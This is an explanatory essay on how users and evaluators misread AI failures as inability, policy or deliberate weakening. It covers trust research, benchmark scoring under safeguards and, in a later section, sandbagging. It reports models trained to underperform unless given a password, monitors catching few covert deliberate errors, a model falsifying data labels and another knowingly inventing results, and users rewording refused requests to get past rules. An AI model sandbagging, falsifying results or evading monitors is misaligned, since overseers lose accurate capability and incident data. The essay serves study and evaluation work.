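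An ordinary bug can do far more damage than a safeguard of this size. During the worst hour of the 2025 incident, bugs affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. If a quarter of those requests got weak answers, and the rest failed at a normal rate of 5 percent, the bugs would account for about 49 percent of the weak answers in that hour. A sudden, widespread decline is more likely to come from such a bug than from a narrow secret rule.

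### False alarms

Users can also think a model has got worse when nothing has changed. Suppose a model fails 5 percent of the time, at random, and a million people each ask it 20 questions a day. The average user gets one weak answer a day, but about 16,000 users (1.6 percent) will get four or more on any given day. Over 22 working days, about 30 percent of users will have at least one such day.

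Most users who have a bad day with an AI will forget about it. Those who post a complaint will find others who had an equally bad day, and together their complaints will seem to confirm that the company has changed something. People who had an ordinary day have no reason to post, so readers see thousands of failures without the millions of other answers that would show how common failures are.

Expectations also rise. In the first week with a new model, the programmer may give it the sort of task the old one failed at and be delighted when it succeeds. A month later she takes that for granted and gives it harder work. If the model still fails 5 percent of the easier tasks but 20 percent of the harder ones, and a third of her requests are now hard, her overall failure rate has doubled to 10 percent even though the model hasn't changed.

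Luck at the start adds to this effect. The people most excited about a new model include many whose first few requests happened to go well. Their later results will tend to be closer to the average, which feels like a decline. This could produce the pattern that 快科技 describes, with praise at launch and complaints a few days later, even if no company changed its models. The complaints about Astra may still be true, because shortages and bugs are also likely in the first busy days after a release.

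The best protection against such errors is to save a set of old requests and run them again, rather than rely on memory. But detecting a small change this way takes many attempts. If a model's success rate fell from 80 to 77 percent, a user would need roughly 2,900 attempts before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical confidence. Laurenzo's thousands of session files were on that scale. A user who gets two bad answers in five tries at the same question can conclude almost nothing about whether the model has changed.

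Companies also have to judge whether complaints reflect a real fault. If Anthropic had dismissed the reports of 2025 and 2026 as the result of rising expectations, the bugs would have lasted longer. It says users helped it find the causes by sending specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Those examples were useful whether or not the senders had guessed the cause correctly.

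## How a wrong explanation distorts trust

Even if a user's complaint helps engineers find a bug, she still has to decide whether to rely on the assistant again, and her decision depends heavily on what she thinks went wrong.

### Three parts of trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed a model of trust between people in organizations that later research on robots has borrowed. They treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, whether or not one can monitor it. Three qualities make a person seem worth that risk:

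- **Ability** means having the skills for a particular kind of task. A brilliant analyst may be hopeless with customers.
- **Benevolence** means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** means following principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

Each quality can be missing while the others are present. Mayer and colleagues imagine a mentor who knows the business thoroughly and is known to be honest, but has no particular attachment to the employee she advises. The employee may hesitate to tell her about a mistake because she might use the information in whatever way suits the company.

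John Lee and Katrina See adapted these ideas to automation, as Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. Ability became performance (what the system does and how reliably), integrity became process (how it works and whether that suits the task), and benevolence became purpose (why its designers built it). On this view, any good or bad intentions belong to the designers.

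Inability and hidden intent fit these categories fairly well, but policy does not:

| User's explanation | Ability or performance | Integrity or process | Benevolence or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Falls for that task | Little reason to change | Little reason to change |
| Policy | The model's skill is unaffected, but the product still fails to help | Depends on whether the user accepts the rule | Depends on whom the rule protects |
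| Hidden intent | May even rise, since holding back requires skill | Falls | Falls |

Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, a company has integrity if it follows principles that the user finds acceptable. A company that applies a published rule consistently is following its principles, but users may disagree about whether the rule is acceptable, so the same notice about the rule can reassure one user and offend another. Benevolence is also hard to judge, because a rule against helping with weapons protects strangers but may do nothing for the person asking.

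Being predictable doesn't make a system trustworthy either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know what she will do, so they tell her nothing. A model that always declines to discuss a subject is predictable in the same way, which helps users plan around the limit but gives them no reason to approve of it.

### Ignorance or intent

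In a well-known experiment, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) varied the explanation for the same failure. For *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, they asked 200 business students to imagine hiring a tax accountant. Each student watched a job interview in which the recruiter said the applicant's last employer had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax code, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and took responsibility, or denied it and blamed office politics.

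The students rated her on scales from 1 to 7:

| Accusation | Her response | Competence | Integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Intent | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Intent | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The applicant seemed over a point more competent when she was accused of filing the wrong return deliberately rather than out of ignorance. Apologizing helped her when she was accused of ignorance but hurt her in the deliberate case.

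Kim and colleagues explain this by a difference in how people judge skill and honesty. People treat one success as strong evidence of competence because unskilled people cannot produce skilled work, but they treat one failure as only weak evidence against it because skilled people have bad days. They treat a single theft as decisive evidence of dishonesty because they believe honest people do not steal, while honest behavior proves little because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them. Someone who apologizes for ignorance therefore admits little and promises to improve, whereas someone who apologizes for fraud confirms that they are dishonest.

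One success is weaker evidence of general skill in a chatbot than in an accountant, because a model can solve a hard problem and fail at an easier one a minute later. A single deception is better evidence about the company, since a user who learns that it secretly weakened one answer has reason to wonder about all the others.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accounting board that the applicant was guilty or innocent. When the board found that she had acted out of ignorance, students rated her integrity at 2.62 if she had denied it and 4.60 if she had apologised, so lying about a gap in her knowledge made them doubt her character. When the board found that she had acted intentionally, they rated her integrity about equally low after a denial (2.72) and an apology (2.63), but were much less willing to hire her after the false denial (2.82 against 4.07).

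This gives companies some incentive to deny deliberate weakening as long as nobody can check. However, Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication researchers have generally recommended that companies apologize. The students were also judging a stranger in a short video, whereas a daily user has a history with an assistant.

### The same question with robots

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, adapted the design to a tablet game that 82 people played against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to freeze the player's spaceship, but later froze it for 15 seconds. It then either said it had hit the wrong button or exclaimed, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied freezing the spaceship.

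In the next round, the players could freeze the robot in return. They were more likely to retaliate if the robot seemed to have frozen them on purpose, or if it had denied freezing them. This was real retaliation, because freezing an opponent earned players about 58 points on average, while the alternative earned about 90.

The harm from denial seems to contradict the accountant study, but participants in the two studies had different evidence of guilt. Kim and colleagues' students had heard only a rumour, while Sebo and colleagues' players had just watched the robot do what it denied. A company that denies weakening its answers is in a similar position to the accountant while users only suspect it, and to the robot once somebody publishes logs showing that it did.

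Other studies testing whether the pattern holds for robots have had mixed results. Kox and colleagues note that in some studies denial worked better after a breach of integrity and apology after a failure of ability, while others found the opposite. Zhang (2021) concluded from an online experiment with 743 observations that people do not divide a robot's failures into competence and integrity as clearly as they divide a person's. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* reports that failures of ability dampened people's mood more when the partner was a robot, while breaches of integrity or benevolence dampened it more when the partner was human. But Kox and colleagues found no difference between human and robot partners.

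#### An error or a choice

Most of these studies represent bad intent as selfishness or broken promises, which are poor models of a safety rule. Kox and colleagues tested something closer to a policy. Their participants followed a human or robot partner on a simulated military mission, and the partner was supposed to warn them of danger. After the participants ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

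The first explanation repaired participants' ratings of their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired only the ability rating. If chatbot users react the same way, an honest statement that "we chose not to" will restore confidence in the model's skill but leave doubts about whose interests the company puts first. The comparison is limited because the partner's choice had put participants in danger, while most refusals only withhold help.

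People may accept a choice more readily when it has a good reason. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people fought fires in a computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when called. It told half the players only "I'm busy", and told the rest that it first had to help someone leave the building. It returned after 30 seconds in both cases.

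Trust, which players rated from 1 to 10, fell at first by a similar amount in both groups:

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Had to help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation helped trust recover, and ratings of the robot's integrity rose over the game among players who received it and fell among those who did not. The players may have judged that rescuing a person was a principle they could accept. A longer questionnaire gives weaker support, since overall trust fell by almost the same amount with the explanation (5.79 points) as without it (6.35 points). Webb and colleagues report that only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two drops differ.

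Users may also prefer an explanation that blames nobody. Webb and colleagues describe earlier work by Bai and Chen, in which a robot departed from a person's directions and gave various reasons for doing so. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside factors and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A company that looked only at such trust ratings would have a reason to describe its own rules as technical difficulties.

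#### What words cannot repair

Many weak answers come with no explanation. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) ran two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, on declining to comment after an accusation of fraud or a lapse of skill. This was a poor response to either accusation because it neither cleared the accused of guilt nor gave any sign that they would improve. It shared the first weakness with apologizing for fraud and the second with denying a lapse of skill.

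Explanations become less effective if the failures continue. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct themselves, cites research in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated violations. Showing that the system had improved could raise trust above its starting level. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes evidence that trust drops more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists timing, severity and a robot's resemblance to a human among the possible reasons results vary so much.

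### From one error to the whole system

A user also has to decide how much one failure should count against everything else the system does. Suppose the programmer has seen her assistant succeed in 18 of 20 similar tasks, and then it fails once. The success rate she has observed drops from 90 percent to about 86 percent. That would rarely justify giving up on the assistant, unless the failure revealed a lasting problem.

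In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people lose confidence in a statistical algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In five studies, participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, and then chose which one would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it over an inferior human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

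Later work narrowed the finding. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments on statistical predictions in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error shrank or the human's grew. People were therefore responding to the size of the error rather than simply rejecting any machine that was ever wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

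Unlike a chatbot's refusal or vague reply, a forecast has a number that turns out to be close or far off. Participants in these experiments were also responding to real errors by the algorithm, even if they overreacted. If a classifier had blocked the programmer's twenty-first request, there would have been no error to react to, and her estimate should have stayed at 90 percent.

### Four paths to misplaced reliance

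Together, these findings and the causes of weak answers suggest four ways a wrong explanation can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little. Researchers have measured parts of some of them, but apparently none from beginning to end.

| Real cause | User's explanation | Likely result | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Inability | Abandons tasks the system does well | Measured for real errors, inferred for policy |
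| Inability | Policy | Rewords the request and overtrusts the answer | Inferred |
| Inability | Hidden intent | Discounts sound answers | Measured for real manipulation, inferred for false suspicion |
| Covert weakening | Inability or a true negative result | Drops a good idea | Inferred |

#### Policy mistaken for inability

Suppose a classifier sends the programmer's question about her training pipeline to a weaker model, and she misses the notice. She concludes that the assistant is bad at anything technical and stops asking it about her booking database, where it would succeed nine times in ten. If a success saves her 30 minutes and a failure wastes 10, she loses an average of 26 minutes for each question she no longer asks (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10). At ten questions a month, that adds up to more than four hours.

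A user who has given up never sees a good answer about the database, even though just one would be strong evidence of skill and should easily correct this mistake. Someone who suspects the assistant of being too cautious keeps testing it, and may discover that she is wrong.

Research on algorithm aversion supports the second half of this path, since it shows people abandoning a useful system after an apparent failure. The evidence for the first half is weaker. In Zheng and colleagues' study, ratings of vague replies suggest that users can overlook a restriction, but no participants then chose whether to use the chatbot for a different task.

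#### Inability mistaken for policy

The opposite mistake keeps people trying when they should stop. Suppose the programmer asks about an obscure setting in an old database program, and the assistant says it can't help because it has no reliable information. She assumes an oversensitive rule blocked the answer, says the question is for a training course, and asks again. On her fourth try, the assistant makes up a detailed answer.

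She now has a special reason to believe the new answer, because if a rule had been holding back a good answer, getting past the rule should have released it. Rewording does sometimes release a withheld answer, as it did with OpenAI's o3, so users can learn the habit from real successes and then apply it when no better answer was being withheld.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each rewording has a 40 percent chance of producing an answer, and only 20 percent of those answers are correct. Of 100 users who try up to five times, about 92 will get an answer (1 − 0.6⁵). About 18 of them will get a correct answer, and the other 74 or so will have put effort into getting a false one.

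The evidence for this path is circumstantial. Kireyev's logs show that some users repeated a refused request, but not why. Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, which would encourage users to persist. They also found that a system's occasional refusals did not increase people's trust in its answers to other questions, but a user may feel differently about an answer she believes she has extracted. She may also feel some control because she shaped the question. Dietvorst and colleagues found that control made people accept imperfect algorithms, though their participants were adjusting forecasts rather than rewording prompts.

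Researchers could test this idea by having a model decline questions it cannot answer and telling some participants that a safety rule was responsible. They could then let all participants reword the questions and measure how often each group acted on a false answer.

#### Inability mistaken for hidden intent

A user who suspects sabotage may reject good advice along with the bad. If she thinks the company weakens answers about machine learning to hold back rivals, she has reason to doubt even a correct diagnosis that her labels are shuffled. She might spend a day checking it, or ignore it and leave the fault unfixed.

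*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models. Its results show how suspicion affects judgements of quality. After a debriefing about hidden manipulation, the 250 people in the control group rated the advice's accuracy 0.98 points lower, at 3.93, and their intended reliance on it 0.61 points lower, at 3.63. Ratings fell less among the 238 people who had used the interface, but they ended lower, at 3.15 for accuracy and 2.81 for reliance.

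The advice stayed the same while what people knew about its purpose changed. Since the manipulation was real, they were probably right to trust the advice less. The experiment does not show how they would treat an honest model falsely accused of manipulation.

A pilot study by Kim and colleagues shows that an unproven accusation can damage trust in a person. They asked 71 students to rate the accountant just before and just after hearing the charge, with no response from her. When she was accused of acting intentionally, her integrity rating fell from 5.11 to 2.14, and her competence rating also fell, from 5.57 to 3.68. Kim and colleagues think the students may have expected further bad news. A user who sees a suspicious answer is in a similar position, because the company is not there to reply.

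Being cleared of deliberate fraud helped the accountant a great deal. In the second main experiment, students who learned that she was innocent, after she had denied the fraud, rated her integrity 5.30 and their likelihood of hiring her 5.67. But chatbots have no equivalent of an accounting board to rule on individual answers, so a false suspicion could remain after the bug that caused it is fixed.

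#### Covert weakening mistaken for an honest result

Covert weakening can mislead a user who isn't suspicious at all. If she thinks the assistant merely lacks skill on the subject, she may misjudge the model, but she will still have good reason not to rely on that answer and can look for help elsewhere. The greater danger is that she accepts the answer as an honest result and concludes that her idea doesn't work. Ready's complaint about Fable 5 included this possibility.

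Suppose the programmer has a new idea for ranking hotels and gives it a 30 percent chance of being good. She asks the assistant to build and test it. With honest help, a good idea would show an improvement 80 percent of the time, and a bad idea would appear to do so 10 percent of the time by luck. The test shows no improvement. By Bayes' rule, the chance that her idea is good is now

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

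so she reasonably drops it. But suppose the assistant had secretly built a poor version, in which even a good idea would show an improvement only 20 percent of the time. The correct calculation would then be

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28

and the test would have told her almost nothing. She would have abandoned the idea with confidence because of a failure that was barely evidence against it.

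An ordinary coding error can do the same damage and, judging by the earlier estimates, is usually the more likely cause. But a user who expects ordinary errors can look for them, for example by checking that the program reproduces a known result. If a safeguard weakens only certain kinds of work, the program might pass that check while the safeguard spoils the new experiment. Repeating the test with the same assistant might not help, because the safeguard could spoil it again. She would learn more by having another company's model, or a colleague, build the idea from scratch before she discards it.

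## What misattribution does to evaluation and oversight

Professional evaluators have more time and better tools than the programmer with the travel site, but they too have to work out whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability, was following a rule, or deliberately underperformed. Their answer affects many more people than hers, because developers use test results to judge how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs.

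### A score that two models earned

Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The two models have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has the extra safeguards. A full run has 445 trials, five for each task. When a classifier flagged something during a Fable 5 trial, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of that trial.

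| Model | Score | Trials that Opus 4.8 finished |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | None |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | All |

If the flagged trials were typical, Fable 5's score should be a weighted mix of the other two:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

The actual score was 2.6 points lower, or about 12 trials out of 445.

The flagged trials were probably not typical. The mix assumes that Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points on every kind of task, but the classifiers flag subjects such as cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 is far ahead. The flagged trials would account for all of Fable 5's 3.7-point shortfall against Mythos 5 if they scored about 17.7 points lower than Mythos 5 would have scored on them (3.7 ÷ 0.209). That is possible, and it would leave Mythos 5 about 2 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on everything else.

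The handover may also have hurt the result, because Opus 4.8 had to continue another model's half-finished work with less time left. But a stronger model had done the first part, which could have helped.

Chance could also explain the 2.6-point gap between the predicted and actual scores. If every trial were independent, the gap's standard error would be about 2.1 points, and a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. The real noise is probably smaller, because all three models faced the same tasks and a model tends to pass or fail a given task consistently. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

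Without the 20.9 percent figure, most readers would have blamed the public version's score on limited ability. They would have seen a gain of 1.6 points over the previous model, when the underlying model had improved by 5.3. Anyone tracking the pace of AI progress from the public version would have missed about 70 percent of the gain. By contrast, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same (80 and 80.3 percent) on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software.

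Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its ProgramBench results. In that test, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, a kind of task that the cybersecurity classifiers block. A zero would have described the product accurately but badly understated the model's ability, since Mythos 5 scored between 84 and 93 percent.

### How outside testers counted refusals

Independent testers could not get access to Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to score refusals by Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes several approaches. The testing firm Artificial Analysis accepted Opus 4.8's answers for about 8 percent of the tasks in its index and published a blended score that put Fable 5 first.

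Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 percent and ranked 94th. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 94.1 percent in Anthropic's own test. The 55.56 percent score is useful to a biologist deciding whether to subscribe, but anyone who reads it as a measure of scientific knowledge mistakes a policy limit for a capability limit. Opus 4.8 earned about 38 of the 93 points in the higher score, so that score doesn't measure Fable 5's knowledge alone.

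Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's. This required searching the logs, because the coding tool recorded each switch between the models as a separate event and not in the answer. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it finished alone, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. A tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

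Even a missing score can result from a policy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

### Kapoor's objection

These testers could at least find out when a rule had applied. The first version of Fable 5's safeguard for AI development gave them no record of this, because it weakened answers without a notice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, objected that outside evaluators could not tell a model failure from the effect of a hidden safeguard.

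The objection can be put as an equation. If a hidden safeguard touches a share *c* of the tasks, the model's average score on untouched tasks is *a*, and its average on touched tasks is *w*, then:

observed score = (1 − c) × a + c × w

An evaluator sees only the overall score. A score of 70 could come from a model that scores 70 with no interference, or from one that scores 78 on four-fifths of the tasks and is held to 38 on the rest (0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 38 = 70). Repeating the test would measure the overall score more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two cases. A list of the affected tasks would, because the evaluator could then compute *a*, the model's score on the unaffected tasks.

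Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect 0.03 percent of traffic doesn't address Kapoor's concern. Very little ordinary traffic involves frontier AI development, but a benchmark designed to measure that ability might consist almost entirely of such work. The evaluators who most needed a reliable score would therefore have been the most affected.

### Refusals in risk assessments

A developer that counts refusals as failures can underestimate what its model could do if misused. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would not be bound by its classifiers. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance through such a theft. It therefore bases its assessment of dangerous abilities on Mythos 5 and on a "helpful-only" version with the trained refusals removed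 as well.

OpenAI sometimes makes the opposite adjustment. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it counts refusals on some biology tests as correct answers to get a cautious upper limit. One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats 80 percent, an expert panel's score, as a warning level. The published percentages imply that the adjustment changed 16 answers from wrong to right. The card's table also includes a third method, which excludes those 16 answers.

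| Treatment of the 16 answers | Calculation | Score | Above 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38 ÷ 60 | 63.3% | No |
| Left out | 38 ÷ 44 | 86.4% | Yes |
| Right | 54 ÷ 60 | 90.0% | Yes |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves out questions the model refused. That is a reasonable compromise if the model would have done about as well on those as on the rest, but a model may refuse the hardest or most dangerous questions more often.

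Counting refusals as successes is the safer mistake when the aim is to avoid missing a danger. But a model that refused every question would then score 100 percent, so a developer can make its model more cautious and see its measured danger rise. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores are probably artefacts of counting refusals this way. OpenAI largely agrees and attributes the jumps mostly to safety training.

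OpenAI also tests a helpful-only version for its most serious biological risk level, which avoids much of the guesswork about why a model scores low. On one test, models predicted how mutations would affect a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. Both were well below the warning level of 0.60, so refusals probably don't explain Astra's low score.

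A helpful-only version is still a substitute for the released model, and its training may have changed more than its willingness to help. Anthropic expects its helpful-only model to have roughly the same dangerous abilities as the final Mythos 5, but says it did not compare them directly.

### Sandbagging by a model

Removing the rules does not help if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring lower than it could. Anthropic is most concerned about a model that recognises a safety test and hides a dangerous ability because a high score would bring closer scrutiny or tighter safeguards. The low score would then look like evidence that the model lacks the ability.

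#### An experiment with known sandbaggers

Investigators rarely know a real model's true abilities, so Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made models whose abilities they knew. One team trained two models, code-named Cedar and Oak, to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password or similar trigger. Each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger, which showed that it still had the ability.

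The team added three honest models that were easy to suspect. One overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked too big for its modest scores.

A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They read answers, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90 percent confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and they named Cedar as the only model fit for release.

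One of Cedar's answers suggests why this was so hard. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar said 8 without the password and 11, the correct answer, with it. A much smaller model, answering honestly, said 6. Both wrong answers look like careless counting.

The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This raised their total to two out of five, slightly worse than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. Their best method was to train a model briefly on a single correct example from the test. Across the study, this restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too. A higher score after training therefore showed that the first score was too low, but not that the model had underperformed on purpose. Knowing the true ability may be enough for a risk assessment.

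Taylor and colleagues warn against treating these results as a general detection rate, since they come from ten models (including five in a practice round) and one team of investigators. The models were also trained directly to sandbag and did not do so because of any goal of their own. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might leave more evidence or resist attempts to recover its abilities.

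#### Checks on released models

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests on a helpful-only version, 500 from cybersecurity tasks and 240 from tests of AI research. An older model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low effort or anything else that seemed strange. A researcher then read the nine transcripts whose scores passed a low threshold.

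- In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper effort.
- In two, its reasoning stated that it would not try too hard at a harmful part of a biology task.
- In one, the model declined to use a trick that would have made its program look faster than it was.

Anthropic found no worrying sandbagging by the final Mythos 5. But the two biology cases are awkward because the company had tried to train such scruples away in order to measure ability. If the remaining scruples had lowered the score, the effect of a leftover policy would have looked like inability. Anthropic doubts that they made much difference, partly because the outputs did not seem clearly worse than usual and partly because its most important biology tests used harmless tasks. In the ninth case, honesty would have caused any loss of score.

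The check has an obvious weakness, because the researcher read only what the grading model had flagged. Anthropic calls the check lightweight and says that none of the tests it covered was critical to its risk decisions. In September 2026 Anthropic ran a similar check on 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1 and its helpful-only version, and the grader scored none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

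A lack of flags is less reassuring the more sandbagging the grader misses. If a share *p* of transcripts contain sandbagging and the grader catches a share *r* of those, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* transcripts is (1 − p × r)ⁿ. With 800 transcripts and a perfect grader, a sandbagging rate of about 0.4 percent would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one flag. If the grader caught only a tenth of the cases, the rate would have to be nearly 4 percent to give the same chance, and if it caught none, the lack of flags would be no evidence about the rate.

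OpenAI measured that catch rate for its own monitors. It told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of an earlier model's, GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of the monitoring OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on these questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

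Astra did this on instruction, so the test measured its ability, not its inclination. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same point about its monitoring findings in general. But inclination is hard to measure when a model's reasoning often mentions being evaluated. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such mentions in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at one high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw strong evidence in either direction.

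### Incident reports and investigators' time

People who run AI systems record failures after release, and if they record the wrong cause, they fix the wrong thing. They can easily mistake a deliberate failure for a bug. In a simulated research task that Apollo set, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Anyone who saw only the finished data would probably take a false label for an ordinary mistake and correct it, which would leave the model just as likely to falsify other labels.

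Anthropic describes a similar ambiguity in a coding session. An early version of Mythos 5.1 compared two strategies for a computer game and wrote that one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation indicated that the model was knowingly inventing the result. From the output alone, the claim looks like a hallucination, which is usually an unintended error. Such translations could help separate mistakes from deception, though they can be wrong.

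A policy can also be mistaken for a bug. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the covert safeguard in Fable 5 caused repeated reasoning failures. An engineer who didn't know about the safeguard could have spent days looking for a fault in the model. Visible fallbacks can also make incident reports misleading if the reports name only the product. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse on several measures when less well-behaved substitute models took over part of a conversation, so some bad actions recorded under the Fable name were taken by another model.

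Accusing an honest model wastes time that investigators need elsewhere. If the team in the auditing game had divided its first 160 person-hours evenly, it would have spent 96 of them on three honest models. It later ran out of time to use its best method on the hacking test where Oak was sandbagging. Analysis after the game suggested that the method would have exposed Oak and cleared the padded small model, which the team never trained.

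### Remedies for each cause

Testing a model without its safeguards is the most direct way to measure its ability separately from policy. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions with and without its training against harmful answers, which also reduces the need to trust the company's own figures. The version with safeguards needs testing too, because the public uses it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a company can retune its classifiers at any time, so a score for the public version should be dated.

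Logging every intervention helps evaluators who can access only the public product. A useful log would show, for each step, which model wrote the output, whether a classifier had acted and on what subject. Fable 5's visible fallbacks and refusal codes supply part of this. With a full log, evaluators can publish the share of tasks affected and the score on the rest. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported the share affected but not the score on the rest. Separate scores for the flagged and unflagged trials would have shown how much of the 2.6-point gap came from the flagged tasks.

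Neither remedy catches a model that holds back by choice, since holding back breaks no rule that a log would record. For that case, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a copy of the model on correct example answers to the test before they rely on the model's score. Outside evaluators can do the same only if the developer lets them train the model.

Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded the symptom separately from the suspected cause. Anthropic did this with the one transcript in its September check that the grader marked as strange. It wrote that the model had used malformed commands and then produced gibberish, that this did not appear deliberate, and that no other transcript in the sample showed the same behaviour. If the pattern recurs, an investigator can reconsider the cause without reconstructing what happened.

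## What misattribution does to feedback data

Ordinary users mostly report failures with a thumbs-down button, which records neither the symptom nor its suspected cause. Engineers can separate the two in an incident report. Suppose the programmer asks her assistant to find out who wrote an abusive anonymous review on her site, and it declines because a rule protects people's privacy. She assumes it doesn't know how, and presses thumbs-down. Later it misses the shuffled labels in her training script, and she presses thumbs-down again. The developer now has two identical records, one from a rule that worked as intended and one from a real failure.

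The programmer misjudged the first answer, and the developer can repeat her mistake on a larger scale. If the developer treats both records as signs of poor quality, it may train a reward model to score such answers lower, or decide to loosen the rule. A public leaderboard built on votes can rank the model too low for the same reason. If the programmer had known about the rule and thought it fair, she might not have complained. Her explanation therefore affects the feedback data but is not recorded there.

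User ratings change how models behave. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) recall in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI named an extra reward signal, based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one of the causes. The company could not tell from a thumbs-up whether a user liked an answer's accuracy or its flattery.

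*UXBench* (2026) found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare in a random sample of 400,000 conversation turns. It therefore also infers dissatisfaction from users' behaviour, such as how soon they write again. These signals identify more unhappy users but still don't show why they are unhappy.

### How voters punished refusals

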